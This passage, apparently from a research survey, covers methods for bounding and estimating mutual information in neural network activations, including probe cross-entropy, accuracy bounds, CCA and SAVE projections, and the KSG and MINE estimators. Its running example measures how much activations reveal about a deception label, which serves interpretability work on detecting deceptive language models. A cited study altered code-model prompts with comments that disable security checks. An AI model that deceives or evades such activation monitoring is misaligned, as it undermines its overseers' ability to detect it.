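A probe can provide such a bound. Let $q(y \mid t)$ be the probability that a probe assigns to label $y$ when the activations are $t$. For any probe,

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_t\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the probe's. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

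$$I(T;Y) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}.$$

The cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is the average of $-\log q(y \mid t)$ over new examples. Subtracting it from the entropy of the labels gives the Barber–Agakov lower bound on the mutual information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a short proof and shows that the bound equals the mutual information only when the probe's probabilities equal the true ones.

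Bias in density estimation is not an issue with a probe, because a bad probe can only lower the true value of the bound. A probe can also use all the coordinates, so it needs no projection. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best probe they can find, since a better probe gives a tighter bound. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) used a neural network trained on hidden activations as its probe and measured the cross-entropy on test data.

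The bound depends on how well the probe's probabilities match reality, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the running example, the ideal probe's log odds of deception are $2t$, and its bound equals the full 0.486 bit. Tripling those log odds leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged, so accuracy stays at 84.1%, but the bound drops to 0.18 bit. Quadrupling the original log odds puts it slightly below zero. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) derives the range of possible bounds at a given accuracy. The range is −0.90 to 0.84 bit for a balanced label, 84.1% accuracy and probabilities no lower than 0.01. Kim and colleagues therefore calibrated their probe on a separate tenth of the data with temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a constant.

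An estimator derived from a lower bound can still exceed the true information in practice. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, is not a strict lower bound when it estimates a normalising term from samples. In their tests, a related estimator, SMILE, gave values that were too high when the true information was high. A probe for a yes-or-no label doesn't need to estimate a normalising term from samples, because its two probabilities add up to 1 by construction.

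The cross-entropy also comes from a finite sample, but it is an ordinary average over held-out examples, so its error is easy to control. McAllester and Stratos give an interval that holds for every distribution. If the loss on one example is never more than $F$, the one-sided version of their margin is

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure. The analyst can enforce a maximum loss by limiting the probe's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which gives $F = \ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. In the running example, this costs less than 0.001 bit. With 4,000 held-out answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.129 bit, and the bound is typically 0.357 bit.

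That margin allows for the worst possible distribution of losses. The observed standard deviation, about 0.81 bit per example, gives a smaller margin of 0.021 bit and a bound of 0.465 bit. This assumes that the average loss is roughly Gaussian, which is reasonable for thousands of examples unless the label is very rare.

The label entropy $H(Y)$ is exactly 1 bit if the analyst deliberately balanced the dataset. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it from the sample, and should include its variation in the standard error. The entropy of the observed proportions is too low by about $1/(2N)$ nat on average, which makes the lower bound more conservative.

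### A bound from yes-or-no answers

An even simpler bound uses only whether the probe's answers are right. Let $a$ be its accuracy on a yes-or-no label, and let $H_2(a)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $a$. Anyone who knows the probe's answer needs to learn only whether that answer is correct to know the label, so the remaining uncertainty is at most $H_2(a)$. The answers are a function of the activations, and hence

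$$I(T;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_2(a).$$

In the running example, an accuracy of 84.1% guarantees at least $1 - 0.631 = 0.369$ bit of the 0.486 bit available. The bound also accounts for base rates. For a probe that always answers "no", $H_2(a)$ equals $H(Y)$, so the bound is zero however rare the behaviour is.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) restates an upper bound from a 2016 master's thesis by Meyen. For a balanced label, if the best possible classifier has accuracy $a$, the information is at most $2a - 1$ bits. If that accuracy is 84.1%, the information is between 0.369 and 0.683 bits. The upper bound is not valid for an ordinary probe, because a better classifier might exist. *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves a lower bound for any number of classes, also crediting Meyen.

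With a balanced dataset, the confidence limit on accuracy comes from the binomial distribution. If 84.1% of 4,000 independent answers are correct, the true accuracy is at least about 83.2% with 95% confidence, which gives a lower bound of 0.346 bit on the mutual information. The next table compares typical 95% lower bounds for the running example, using the ideal probe. The true mutual information is 0.486 bit.

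| Held-out answers | Yes-or-no answers | Cross-entropy, any distribution | Cross-entropy, Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.229 | 0.444 |
| 4,000 | 0.346 | 0.357 | 0.465 |
| 40,000 | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.479 |

With 1,000 answers, accuracy gives a better bound than the distribution-free cross-entropy, even though it ignores the probe's confidence. With more data, the accuracy bound can't improve beyond 0.369.

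If the label is not balanced, a table of answers against labels contains more information than accuracy alone. The plug-in estimate from such a table is biased slightly upward. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the bias as about $(r-1)(s-1)/(2n)$ nats for a table with $r$ rows, $s$ columns and $n$ examples. For two rows, two columns and 1,000 examples, that is 0.0007 bit.

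General confidence intervals for such tables can be very wide. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) bounds how far the observed table can be from the true one, then how much the information can change over that distance. In its worst-case form, with 4,000 examples and 95% confidence, the interval extends about 0.57 bit on each side, more than the 0.369 bit being measured. The paper then tightens the interval by using the observed table. *A Tight Lower Bound on the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a tighter lower limit when one variable is binary, and recommends it especially when the proportions are far from equal, as they are for rare behaviour.

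### What each method guarantees

All of these methods need independent held-out examples and a correction for any selection. They also measure information about the recorded label, including its errors. Their other requirements differ:

| Result | What it supports | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross estimate alone | The approximate information in the projection | Small bias |
| Ross estimate minus 1.645 standard errors | A lower bound with about 95% confidence | No important upward bias, roughly Gaussian errors |
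| Permutation test | Some information, of unknown amount | None |
| Probe cross-entropy, Gaussian margin | A lower bound with about 95% confidence | Enough examples for the average to be roughly Gaussian |
| Probe cross-entropy, distribution-free margin | A lower bound with at least 95% confidence | Limited loss, known base rate |
| Probe accuracy with a binomial limit | A lower bound with at least 95% confidence | Known base rate |

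Unlike a linear probe, the nearest-neighbour estimate can detect a relation of any shape within the projection. An analyst can get the same flexibility with a guarantee by using neighbours as the probe. For each held-out answer, the analyst finds the 100 nearest projected answers in the fitting set, counts the deceptive ones, and uses (count + 1)/102 as the probability of deception. The added constants keep the probability away from 0 and 1, so the loss is at most $\ln 102 = 4.6$ nats and the distribution-free margin applies.

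In the running example, estimating each probability from 100 neighbours lowers the bound by only about $1/200$ nat, or 0.007 bit, if the projection is already fixed. If the analyst fits CCA on the same answers used as neighbours, the classes look more separated than they are and the probabilities become overconfident. The bound is then lower but still valid. Using separate examples for CCA and for the neighbours avoids this loss.

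## How much information the projection discards

A lower bound can be valid and still be close to zero. If an analyst embeds the running example in 4,096 coordinates and projects it onto a random direction, the projection keeps on average about 0.0002 bit of the 0.486 available, because that direction hardly overlaps with $t$. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem when both variables are high-dimensional. For two $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose coordinates correlate in matching pairs, projecting each vector onto its own random direction leaves at most $3/(d-1)$ nats of mutual information on average, even when each vector almost determines the other.

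CCA uses labels to choose a better direction, but the only criterion it uses is correlation. How much information the projection discards depends on how the activations encode the label.

### Four cases with known answers

Each case below has a balanced label and several hundred extra coordinates of independent noise. The values are in bits.

| How the label affects the activations | Full activations | CCA direction | Best single direction |
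|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the mean of one coordinate (the running example) | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Changes the spread of one coordinate | 0.269 | about 0 | 0.269 |
| Equals the product of two signs | 1.000 | about 0 | 1.000 |
| Changes the spread of eight coordinates | 0.922 | about 0 | 0.269 |

In the first row, both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, so the CCA direction is sufficient and the projection loss is zero. This holds even if the label shifts the means of hundreds of coordinates, because CCA combines all the shifts into one direction.

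CCA can miss information carried by a difference in spread between classes. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. Large values of either sign then suggest deception, but every direction has zero correlation with the label because the class means are equal. In a finite fitting set, the means differ slightly by chance, and CCA returns a direction determined by that noise.

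Statisticians know this failure from sufficient dimension reduction, the search for a few linear combinations that keep everything a set of variables says about a response. The most widely used method, sliced inverse regression, relies on class means and gives the same direction as CCA for a yes-or-no label. *Sufficient dimension reduction with additional information* (2014) notes that it fails when those means do not differ, and that sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) is the remedy. SAVE whitens the activations, computes the covariance matrix $C_y$ of each class, and keeps the directions with the largest values of

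$$\mathbb{E}\big[(I - C_y)^2\big],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In this example, whitening gives the informative coordinate a variance of 0.2 in one class and 1.8 in the other. The expression is therefore 0.64 along that coordinate and zero along the noise, so SAVE picks the right direction. Directional regression, which *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (2025) describes alongside SAVE, also uses class variances.

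SAVE can overfit too. With 400 coordinates of pure noise and 1,000 examples in each class, random matrix theory predicts that some directions will have class variances of about 0.2 and 1.8 in the fitting set, the same as the real difference here.

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the label be their product $ab$. As in the earlier matching-signs example, every linear combination of $a$ and $b$ has zero correlation with the label, so CCA has no correlation it can use to find an informative direction. Yet the single linear combination $a+b$ determines the label, because it is 2 or −2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

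The projection loses information here because of how CCA chooses the direction, not because the map is linear. A search for the direction with the highest mutual information, such as the max-slicing of Tsur and colleagues, could find $a+b$ given enough examples.

SAVE also succeeds in this case. The two signs have a correlation of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, so SAVE keeps the plane that contains both. SAVE fails when the label is the product of three signs, because any two of them are independent within each class and the class covariances are identical. The sum of the three signs still determines the label, since it is $3$ or $-1$ when the product is $+1$ and $-3$ or $1$ when the product is $-1$.

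**Too few directions.** In the last row of the table, eight coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. All directions within these eight coordinates are equivalent, so no linear method can do better than the following:

| Directions kept | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 0.922 |

This time the linear map itself causes the loss. A single nonlinear number, the sum of the eight squares, keeps all 0.922 bit.

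*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) states that slice-based methods, including SAVE, can give only one direction for a binary response, which makes classification less accurate. That is true of methods based on class means, but SAVE can return more than one direction. In this case, all eight directions have a value of 0.64.

A safety variable made up of several continuous scores can also need several directions. If the scores and the activations are jointly Gaussian, the total information is the sum over canonical pairs, so keeping $k$ pairs discards the information in the others. Suppose one layer has a single pair that shares 1 bit, and another has four pairs that share 0.5 bit each. With $k=1$, the first layer appears twice as informative, although the second holds twice as much information in total. Semenenko and colleagues warn of such reversals when dependence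 is spread more evenly across components.

An analyst can make CCA sensitive to spread and to products of two coordinates by adding squares and pairwise products to the activation vector. The squared coordinate in the second case has a mean of 1 for honest answers and 9 for deceptive ones, and the product $ab$ in the third case is the label itself. The data processing inequality still applies because the added terms are fixed functions of the activations. Since 4,096 coordinates would produce about 8.4 million such terms, the analyst must first reduce the activations, for example to 50 principal components, which give 1,275 terms.

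That reduction can also lose information. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, prove that PCA can discard all the information, however much there is, even though it is the linear compression with the smallest reconstruction error. They also show that compression loses no information if the discarded part is noise independent of both the signal and the label, and the signal can be recovered exactly from what remains.

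### CCA when the observations are nonlinear

Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, tested how well CCA recovers both the amount of shared information and the number of dimensions that carry it. They generated pairs of low-dimensional latent variables, meaning hidden variables from which the observed data are computed. They then mapped each side to 500 observed coordinates, either linearly or through a fixed random neural network with 1,024 hidden units. There were two kinds of latent variable:

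- four jointly Gaussian pairs that share 0.5 bit each, for a total of 2 bits;
- a single pair drawn from eight equally likely Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, with a correlation of about 0.97 within each cluster.

They compared CCA with neural estimators that compress each side to $k$ numbers, and increased $k$ until the estimate stopped rising. Each of the 20,000 training steps used a new batch of 128 examples, so overfitting to a fixed dataset could not explain the results.

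CCA recovered the information and the dimension in only one of the four combinations, the Gaussian latents with a linear map. Gulati and colleagues' neural estimator found the correct dimension in all four. A more common estimator design, which scores pairs by a dot product, levelled off at five dimensions instead of four for the Gaussian latents and needed far too many dimensions for the clusters.

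"CCA" in this experiment means the Gaussian formula applied to the canonical correlations, without a KSG step. Gulati and colleagues attribute its failure under nonlinear maps to spurious correlations. For example, a Gaussian pair $(u,v)$ with a correlation of 0.707 shares 0.5 bit. A nonlinear map can make $u^2$ and $v^2$ available as linear combinations of the observed coordinates. These squares are uncorrelated with $u$ and $v$ but have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, so CCA treats them as a new pair and the formula adds 0.21 bit. This counts the same information twice, because $u$ determines $u^2$. If the map makes all the higher polynomials available too, the total reaches 0.90 bit.

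Abdelaleem and colleagues saw the same inflation with ten latent variables mapped to 500 coordinates, where the estimate rose as they kept more canonical pairs. This is evidence against the Gaussian formula and against using the number of canonical correlations to measure dimension, but it doesn't show how much information CCA followed by KSG would lose. KSG estimates the information in all the kept coordinates jointly, so it should not count $u$ and $u^2$ separately, although every extra coordinate may add to its bias.

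### Latent mutual information

A neural network can replace the linear projection. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, call their version latent mutual information:

1. Split the examples into two halves.
2. On one half, train an encoder for each variable that compresses it to eight numbers. Four decoders, trained at the same time, reconstruct each variable from each of the two codes.
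3. Encode the other half and apply KSG to the codes.

The codes are useful here because the decoders predict one variable from the other's code. Ordinary compression keeps whatever varies most, which may be unrelated to the other variable. Gowri and colleagues prove that reducing the cross-prediction error lowers an upper bound on the uncertainty about one variable given the other's code. The data processing inequality applies to the trained encoders just as it does to a fixed matrix.

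In the main benchmark, Gaussian vectors had between 10 and 5,000 coordinates, but only one to nine dimensions carried the dependence. Half of the other coordinates were copies of these dimensions, and half were noise. With 2,000 examples and up to 2 bits of true information, KSG on the raw vectors failed almost completely above 100 coordinates. Latent mutual information stayed stable up to 5,000 and had the smallest error in 83% of the settings tested.

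A second test measured how many examples each method needed to get within 0.1 bit of a true value of 1 bit when one dimension carried all the dependence. Latent mutual information never needed more than 4,000. KSG on the raw vectors failed with 13 or more coordinates, even with 10,000 examples.

The method loses this advantage when the dependence involves every coordinate, because eight numbers cannot represent such a dependence. Gowri and colleagues add that the method inherits KSG's failure on variables that nearly determine each other.

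Abdelaleem and colleagues tested it on ten latent variables that shared 4 bits and passed through random networks into 500 coordinates:

| Method | 256 examples (bits) | 16,384 examples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mutual information | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Neural estimator of Abdelaleem and colleagues | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |

KSG on the raw coordinates gave 1 to 2.8 bits, depending on $k$ and the sample. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the low values for latent mutual information to the method's assumption of linear-Gaussian structure and its independent compression of the two variables. That does not match the published design, which trains nonlinear encoders together through cross-prediction. The default code has eight numbers for ten latent variables, but this explains only part of the shortfall, because eight of the ten would still hold 3.2 bits. The rest probably comes from imperfect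 training or from KSG's bias, since KSG works in 16 dimensions here.

For a yes-or-no label, only the activations need compressing, so the network can be a nonlinear probe that predicts the label from them. Its output, the predicted log odds of deception, is a single number that would lose no information about the label if the predictions were perfect. An analyst can train the probe on the fitting set and apply the Ross estimator to its held-out outputs. Overconfidence in the probe does not worsen this estimate as it does the cross-entropy bound, because stretching the log odds barely changes the order of the examples or which of them are neighbours.

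### When low-dimensional structure is enough

Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that accurate estimation in high dimensions requires a dependence with a low-dimensional representation, a network flexible enough to find that representation, and enough examples to cover the latent space. The number of observed coordinates matters much less.

To show this, they held the true information at 4 bits and the observed vectors at 500 coordinates, and varied the number of latent dimensions. The last column follows from their formula for the smallest sample in which any dependence is detectable:

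| Latent dimensions | Information in each (bits) | Result | Examples needed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | Estimate approaches 4 bits | 1 to 2 |
| 100 | 0.04 | Only part recovered with about 100,000 examples | about 550 |
| 500 | 0.008 | Far too low with about 100,000 examples | about 18,000 |

When each dimension holds little information, the required sample size grows roughly as the square of the number of latent dimensions, divided by the total information. This is a minimum, because the formula assumes Gaussian variables and ignores the extra examples needed to learn a nonlinear representation. Estimating the information accurately takes more examples than detecting it.

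A pretrained network can do much of the compression in advance. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired different photographs of the same class from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with 3,072 numbers per image. When they trained everything from scratch, the mutual information estimate was still rising at about 100,000 examples. When they used a fixed pretrained network as the first stage, it quickly settled at about 3 bits. Activations already come from a pretrained model, so there is some reason for optimism, but training may not have encoded a particular safety-relevant label in a simple way.

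### Testing for loss

With real activations the true value is unknown, but an analyst can still look for signs of loss.

Comparing the estimate for the projection with a bound from a nonlinear probe on the full activations can show how much information the projection has lost at minimum. Suppose the Ross estimate for the CCA direction is 0.05 bit and the probe's cross-entropy bound is 0.60 bit. If both have small errors, the projection has lost at least about 0.55 bit. A linear probe would not be enough, because it would miss the same changes in spread and products of signs that CCA misses. If the two numbers agree, either the projection has lost little or the probe has failed to find what is missing.

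An analyst can check for lost information by looking in the discarded directions. Running CCA on them again doesn't help when the label is yes-or-no, because CCA finds only one correlated direction for such a label, so the check always passes. A nonlinear probe can find more, but it needs the projection and the discarded directions together. In the two-signs case, if the analyst kept $a$ and discarded $b$, a probe on $b$ alone would find nothing, even though the projection has lost the full 1 bit. A probe on both $a$ and $b$ would recover it.

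Discarded directions can repeat information that the projection already has, so measuring the information in them can overstate what the projection loses. A better estimate of the loss is how much held-out cross-entropy falls when a probe uses the full activations instead of only the projection. This isn't a strict bound, because either probe may be imperfect.

Gowri and colleagues made test data by drawing pairs of binary labels with a known correlation and replacing each label with a real example of that kind. One version used images of handwritten zeros and ones, and the other used 1,024-dimensional protein language model embeddings, with the species as the label. Across 200 datasets of each type, KSG on the raw vectors ranked the datasets well but gave values that were too low, by different amounts for images and proteins. Latent mutual information stayed close to the values set by the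 label correlation.

The planted values are exact only if the label can be read from the data with certainty. Gowri and colleagues checked this with a linear classifier, which was more than 98% accurate. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy leaves at most 0.14 bit of uncertainty about each label, so the planted values could be slightly too high.

The same idea works for activations. An analyst could collect prompts in English and French, confirm that the activations identify the language almost perfectly, and then flip 10% of the language labels at random. The activations then hold about 0.531 bit of information about each resulting label, and the whole procedure should return a value close to that.

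A harder test would put French questions and English statements in one class, and English questions and French statements in the other. The label is then the product of two signs, one for language and one for sentence type. If the activations add a language direction and a question direction, CCA will find almost no signal. Passing either test shows that the procedure can find that kind of signal, but deception might have a different structure.

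### Sweeping the number of dimensions

Another common check is to estimate the information for 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 kept coordinates and see where the estimate levels off. For a yes-or-no label, the directions after the first have to come from SAVE or PCA. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a similar sweep for the size of a neural network's code and warn that the estimates can collapse if the code is too large.

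The change in the average estimate between two points of the sweep is

$$\text{change in estimate} = \text{gain in true information} + \text{change in bias}.$$

A clear rise in the estimate as coordinates are added usually means that the smaller projection had lost information, though with a rare label or a large $k$ the analyst should first rule out upward bias. The true information can't decrease when coordinates are added, so a fall larger than random error must come from the estimator. If the estimate stays flat, the extra coordinates may add nothing, or a growing downward bias may hide what they add. For example, going from 5 to 20 coordinates could add 0.1 bit while the downward bias also grows by 0.1 bit.

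Repeating the sweep on half the data can reveal bias if the estimates change. But when the bias is severe, the change may be too small to see. In the running example with 100 noise coordinates, the estimate was only half the true value, yet it rose by only about 0.007 bit per doubling of the data between 8,000 and 8 million answers. That is less than the random error of a single estimate from 8,000 answers.

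Shuffling the added coordinates is a more direct test. The analyst keeps the first 5 coordinates as they are and shuffles the other 15 between examples, moving each example's 15 values together. The shuffled values have the same distribution as before but no connection to the label, so any fall in the estimate is due to the extra dimensions. The possible results are:

| Estimate with 5 | With 20 | With 5 real and 15 shuffled | Likely explanation |
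|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The extra coordinates add little |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | The extra coordinates add information that bias hides |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The extra coordinates add little and bias lowers the estimate |

The second row needs some caution because real coordinates may partly repeat the first five, and redundant coordinates often bias the estimate less than noise does. The estimate could then stay flat even if the extra coordinates added no information, and comparing them with shuffled coordinates would make them look informative.

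A probe can settle this case because its bound has no nearest-neighbour bias. If the probe's held-out bound also rises by more than the random error between 5 and 20 coordinates, the extra coordinates probably add information. If it stays flat, planting a signal that depends on the later coordinates will show whether the procedure could have detected a gain.

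## Measurements on neural network activations

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a language model, from CCA through a nearest-neighbour estimate to a lower bound on information about a safety-relevant label. Researchers have used parts of it. Kim and colleagues came closest in purpose with their work on a robot heating wax, which used a real safety label and gave lower bounds, but they computed those bounds from a linear probe's predicted probabilities, without nearest neighbours. The studies that did use nearest-neighbour estimates on activations measured information about things like digit classes, game levels and pieces of code. They show how the estimators behave on real networks, but not how much information about deception a language model's activations contain.

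### Game-playing agents

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined agents that learn to play video games from rewards. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The two can share one network that turns screen images into activations, or each can have its own. Garcin and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on 16 games with 200 training levels each. They sampled 4,096 moments of play and estimated the mutual information between the activations and several variables. They used Ross's estimator for discrete variables, such as the level, and KSG for continuous ones, both with $k=3$.

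The next table gives the change in each estimate when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one, for a common training algorithm called PPO:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The level being played | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken, from activations before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| The activations at the next moment | −96% | +324% |

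The actor and critic specialised in similar ways under two other training algorithms.

Garcin and colleagues also estimated what share of the information in the screen images, which have 12,288 numbers each, survived in the activations. The activations are a function of the image, so by the data processing inequality the true share cannot exceed 1. Some estimates exceeded 1 because the estimator underestimated the information in the images, and Garcin and colleagues replaced those values with 1.

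This cap makes some of the results hard to interpret. For the actor's information about actions, all 17 variants of two algorithms have an average share of 100.0% with a standard error of zero. Noisy estimates would be unlikely to agree that closely without the cap, so it probably hides how far they exceeded 100%. Shares below 100% may also be too high, since they have the same kind of denominator.

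The actor kept 89.3% of the available information about future reward with a shared network and 90.1% with its own. Garcin and colleagues took these similar shares as evidence that the agent was collecting more informative images, rather than that the actor had become better at extracting the information. That inference is reasonable only if the estimator underestimates the information in both sets of images by about the same proportion.

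The figures for levels may also include information that only identifies the attempt an image came from, because images from the same attempt at a level look alike and share a label, as tokens from the same answer do.

### A second estimate on the same networks

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares a nearest-neighbour estimate with one that uses no distances. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each example produces a pattern of units that are on or off. Counting how often each label occurs with each pattern gives a plug-in estimate of the information in the pattern about the label.

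The researchers trained 75 small networks, with three or five hidden layers of 3 to 25 units, and computed every estimate on held-out examples:

| Data | Classes | Held-out examples | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes in a plane | 7 | 2,000 | 2.639 |
| Breast cancer records | 2 | 114 | 0.949 |
| Handwritten digits, reduced to 10 principal components | 10 | 10,000 | 3.319 |

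They call their nearest-neighbour method KSG, but it is the version for discrete labels, with $k=3$.

In the first layer of the digit networks, the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 2.7 to 2.8 bits and the pattern estimate was about 0.95 bits, a gap of roughly 1.8 bits. By the third layer, the gap had narrowed to about 0.65 bits. On the synthetic shapes, the nearest-neighbour estimate fell from about 2.6 to 2.4 bits over five layers, while the pattern estimate rose.

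Both results can be correct, because the two methods measure different quantities. In the first layer, a unit is on exactly when its activation is positive, so the activations determine the on/off pattern. The activations must therefore hold at least as much information about the label as the pattern does, and their sizes can add more. The paper mainly attributes the gap to this extra information, but says the KSG estimate may also be somewhat too high.

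The opposite trends also match theory. In a feed-forward network like these, the activations' information about the label cannot rise with depth. But the researchers' pattern for a given layer also includes the on–off states of all earlier layers. Each new layer can only add detail, so the pattern estimate can never fall with depth, even in an untrained network.

Accuracy gives an independent check on these estimates. On the synthetic shapes, networks with three layers of five units were 97.9% accurate. By Fano's inequality, every layer must then contain at least about 2.44 bits of information about the label, but the pattern estimate at the last layer is only 1.95 bits. That estimate may be accurate for the patterns, but it is clearly too low for the activations themselves. The nearest-neighbour estimate was within 0.02 bit of the label entropy for 23 of the 30 networks trained on these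 data, which fits their high accuracy better.

The same check could show how much of the 1.8-bit gap on digits is real. For example, 90% accuracy would guarantee about 2.5 bits in every layer.

### When activations are identical

The nearest-neighbour estimate failed on five of the cancer networks. In each, all the units in one layer were off for between 23% and 78% of the 114 examples. Those examples then had identical activations in every later layer.

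For a tied example, the third-nearest neighbour in its own class is at distance zero, so the count $m$ of examples within that distance includes all the other examples tied with it. In the worst case, 89 examples were tied, so $m$ was 88 instead of about 3, which lowers each tied example's term in Ross's formula by about 3.5 nats. The estimate for this network was −3.07 bits, and the researchers replaced it with zero.

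That network had learned nothing useful, but the other four had accuracies of 96.5% to 98.2%. For the most accurate one, the accuracy bound guarantees about 0.82 bit on these 114 examples, while the estimate was −0.47 bit before the researchers set it to zero. Setting it to zero hid the strongly negative value, which would have been a useful warning. Adding tiny random noise, the usual remedy for ties, should prevent most of this error.

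Exact ties are unlikely in dense language-model activation vectors, but much more likely in features that are zero on most inputs.

### Neural estimators

Neural networks are the usual alternative to nearest neighbours for estimating mutual information. Mutual information neural estimation, or MINE, trains a network $f$ that takes a pair $(x,y)$ and returns a number. Training adjusts $f$ to maximise

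$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which $y$ comes from a different example. For any fixed $f$, the exact value of this expression is a lower bound on $I(X;Y)$, and the best possible $f$ makes it equal to $I(X;Y)$. In practice, both averages come from a finite sample. A few rare pairs with large values of $f$ can dominate the second average. If the sample misses them, that term is too low, which makes the estimate too high.

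InfoNCE uses a multiple-choice task instead. The network receives $x$ and $K$ candidates for $y$, only one of which is the real partner, and assigns a probability to each. The estimate is $\ln K$ minus the average cross-entropy loss. It cannot exceed $\ln K$, which is 4.85 nats for 128 candidates.

Both methods accept thousands of coordinates, so the analyst can skip the projection. For a yes-or-no label, they have little advantage over the cross-entropy bound from an ordinary probe.

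In *Predicting Through Generation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) used MINE on language models that they had fine-tuned for benchmark tasks. They wanted to show that a model predicts better by writing out its answer than by passing one pooled vector to a classifier. They argue from the data processing inequality that pooling the activations of all tokens into one vector cannot add information about the answer.

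That is correct for the activations of a single model, but their measurements compare models trained separately for each approach. The inequality doesn't relate one model's activations to another's, so the higher estimates for the model that writes out its answer don't test the theorem.

Kowsher and colleagues also varied the amount of compression. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the estimate rose from 0.593 with one principal component to 0.661 with ten, then levelled off, and they found similar curves on other datasets. This resembles the projection sweeps discussed earlier, but the compression is much milder. They describe reducing a table of $n$ tokens by $d$ coordinates to a few rows of $d$ coordinates each. If $d$ is 4,096, ten components still contain 40,960 numbers, far too many for a nearest-neighbour estimate.

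The rise suggests that a single component had lost some of the information. But the rise is only 0.068 in total, and the estimator must be retrained whenever the number of inputs changes. Repeating the training several times, with real and shuffled answers, would show whether the rise is larger than the random error and the change in bias.

### Two estimators on a language model's activations

*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) used both MINE and KSG on language models that write code. The main experiments covered four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 164 programming problems. Tai made small changes to each prompt, such as renaming variables or adding a comment that disables security checks, and tested whether filters could remove their effects. One quantity was the mutual information between the activations for the original and altered prompts. Another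 compared the code that the model wrote in response to each. Both used the last token's activations in the final layer, reduced to 8 principal components, and neither used labels.

Tai first tested the estimators on Gaussian data with a known answer. Each side had three coordinates, and there were 1,200 examples. All values are in nats:

| True information | KSG | MINE | MINE on shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
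| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.38 |

KSG was accurate for weak dependence and about 14% too low for the strongest. On shuffled pairs it stayed within 0.03 nat of zero. MINE was too high in every row, by 0.16 to 0.30 nat, so it would have failed as a lower bound every time. It also gave almost 0.4 nat where there was no information.

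The difference was much larger on activations. In seven comparisons, MINE gave averages of 11.9 to 27.6 nats and KSG gave 3.4 to 3.8. On shuffled pairs, MINE still gave 2.3 to 4.1 nats, while KSG gave between −0.13 and 0.02. Tai concluded that both estimators separate real pairs from shuffled ones, but that their values should be used only for ranking, not as certified amounts of information.

The KSG values have a problem that neither the Gaussian data nor the shuffled pairs could reveal. With 164 examples and $k=3$, the largest value that the first KSG algorithm can return is

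$$\psi(164) - \psi(4) = 3.84 \text{ nats}.$$

Two of the seven estimates are exactly 3.84, and the lowest is 3.37. All seven are so close to the maximum that we can infer little about the true mutual information, except that the dependence is strong.

The MINE estimates don't settle the question either. By McAllester and Stratos's theorem, no distribution-free method can reliably certify more than about 15.2 nats from 164 examples, and five of the seven exceed that. The highest, 27.6 nats, had a standard deviation of 11.7 over three training runs.

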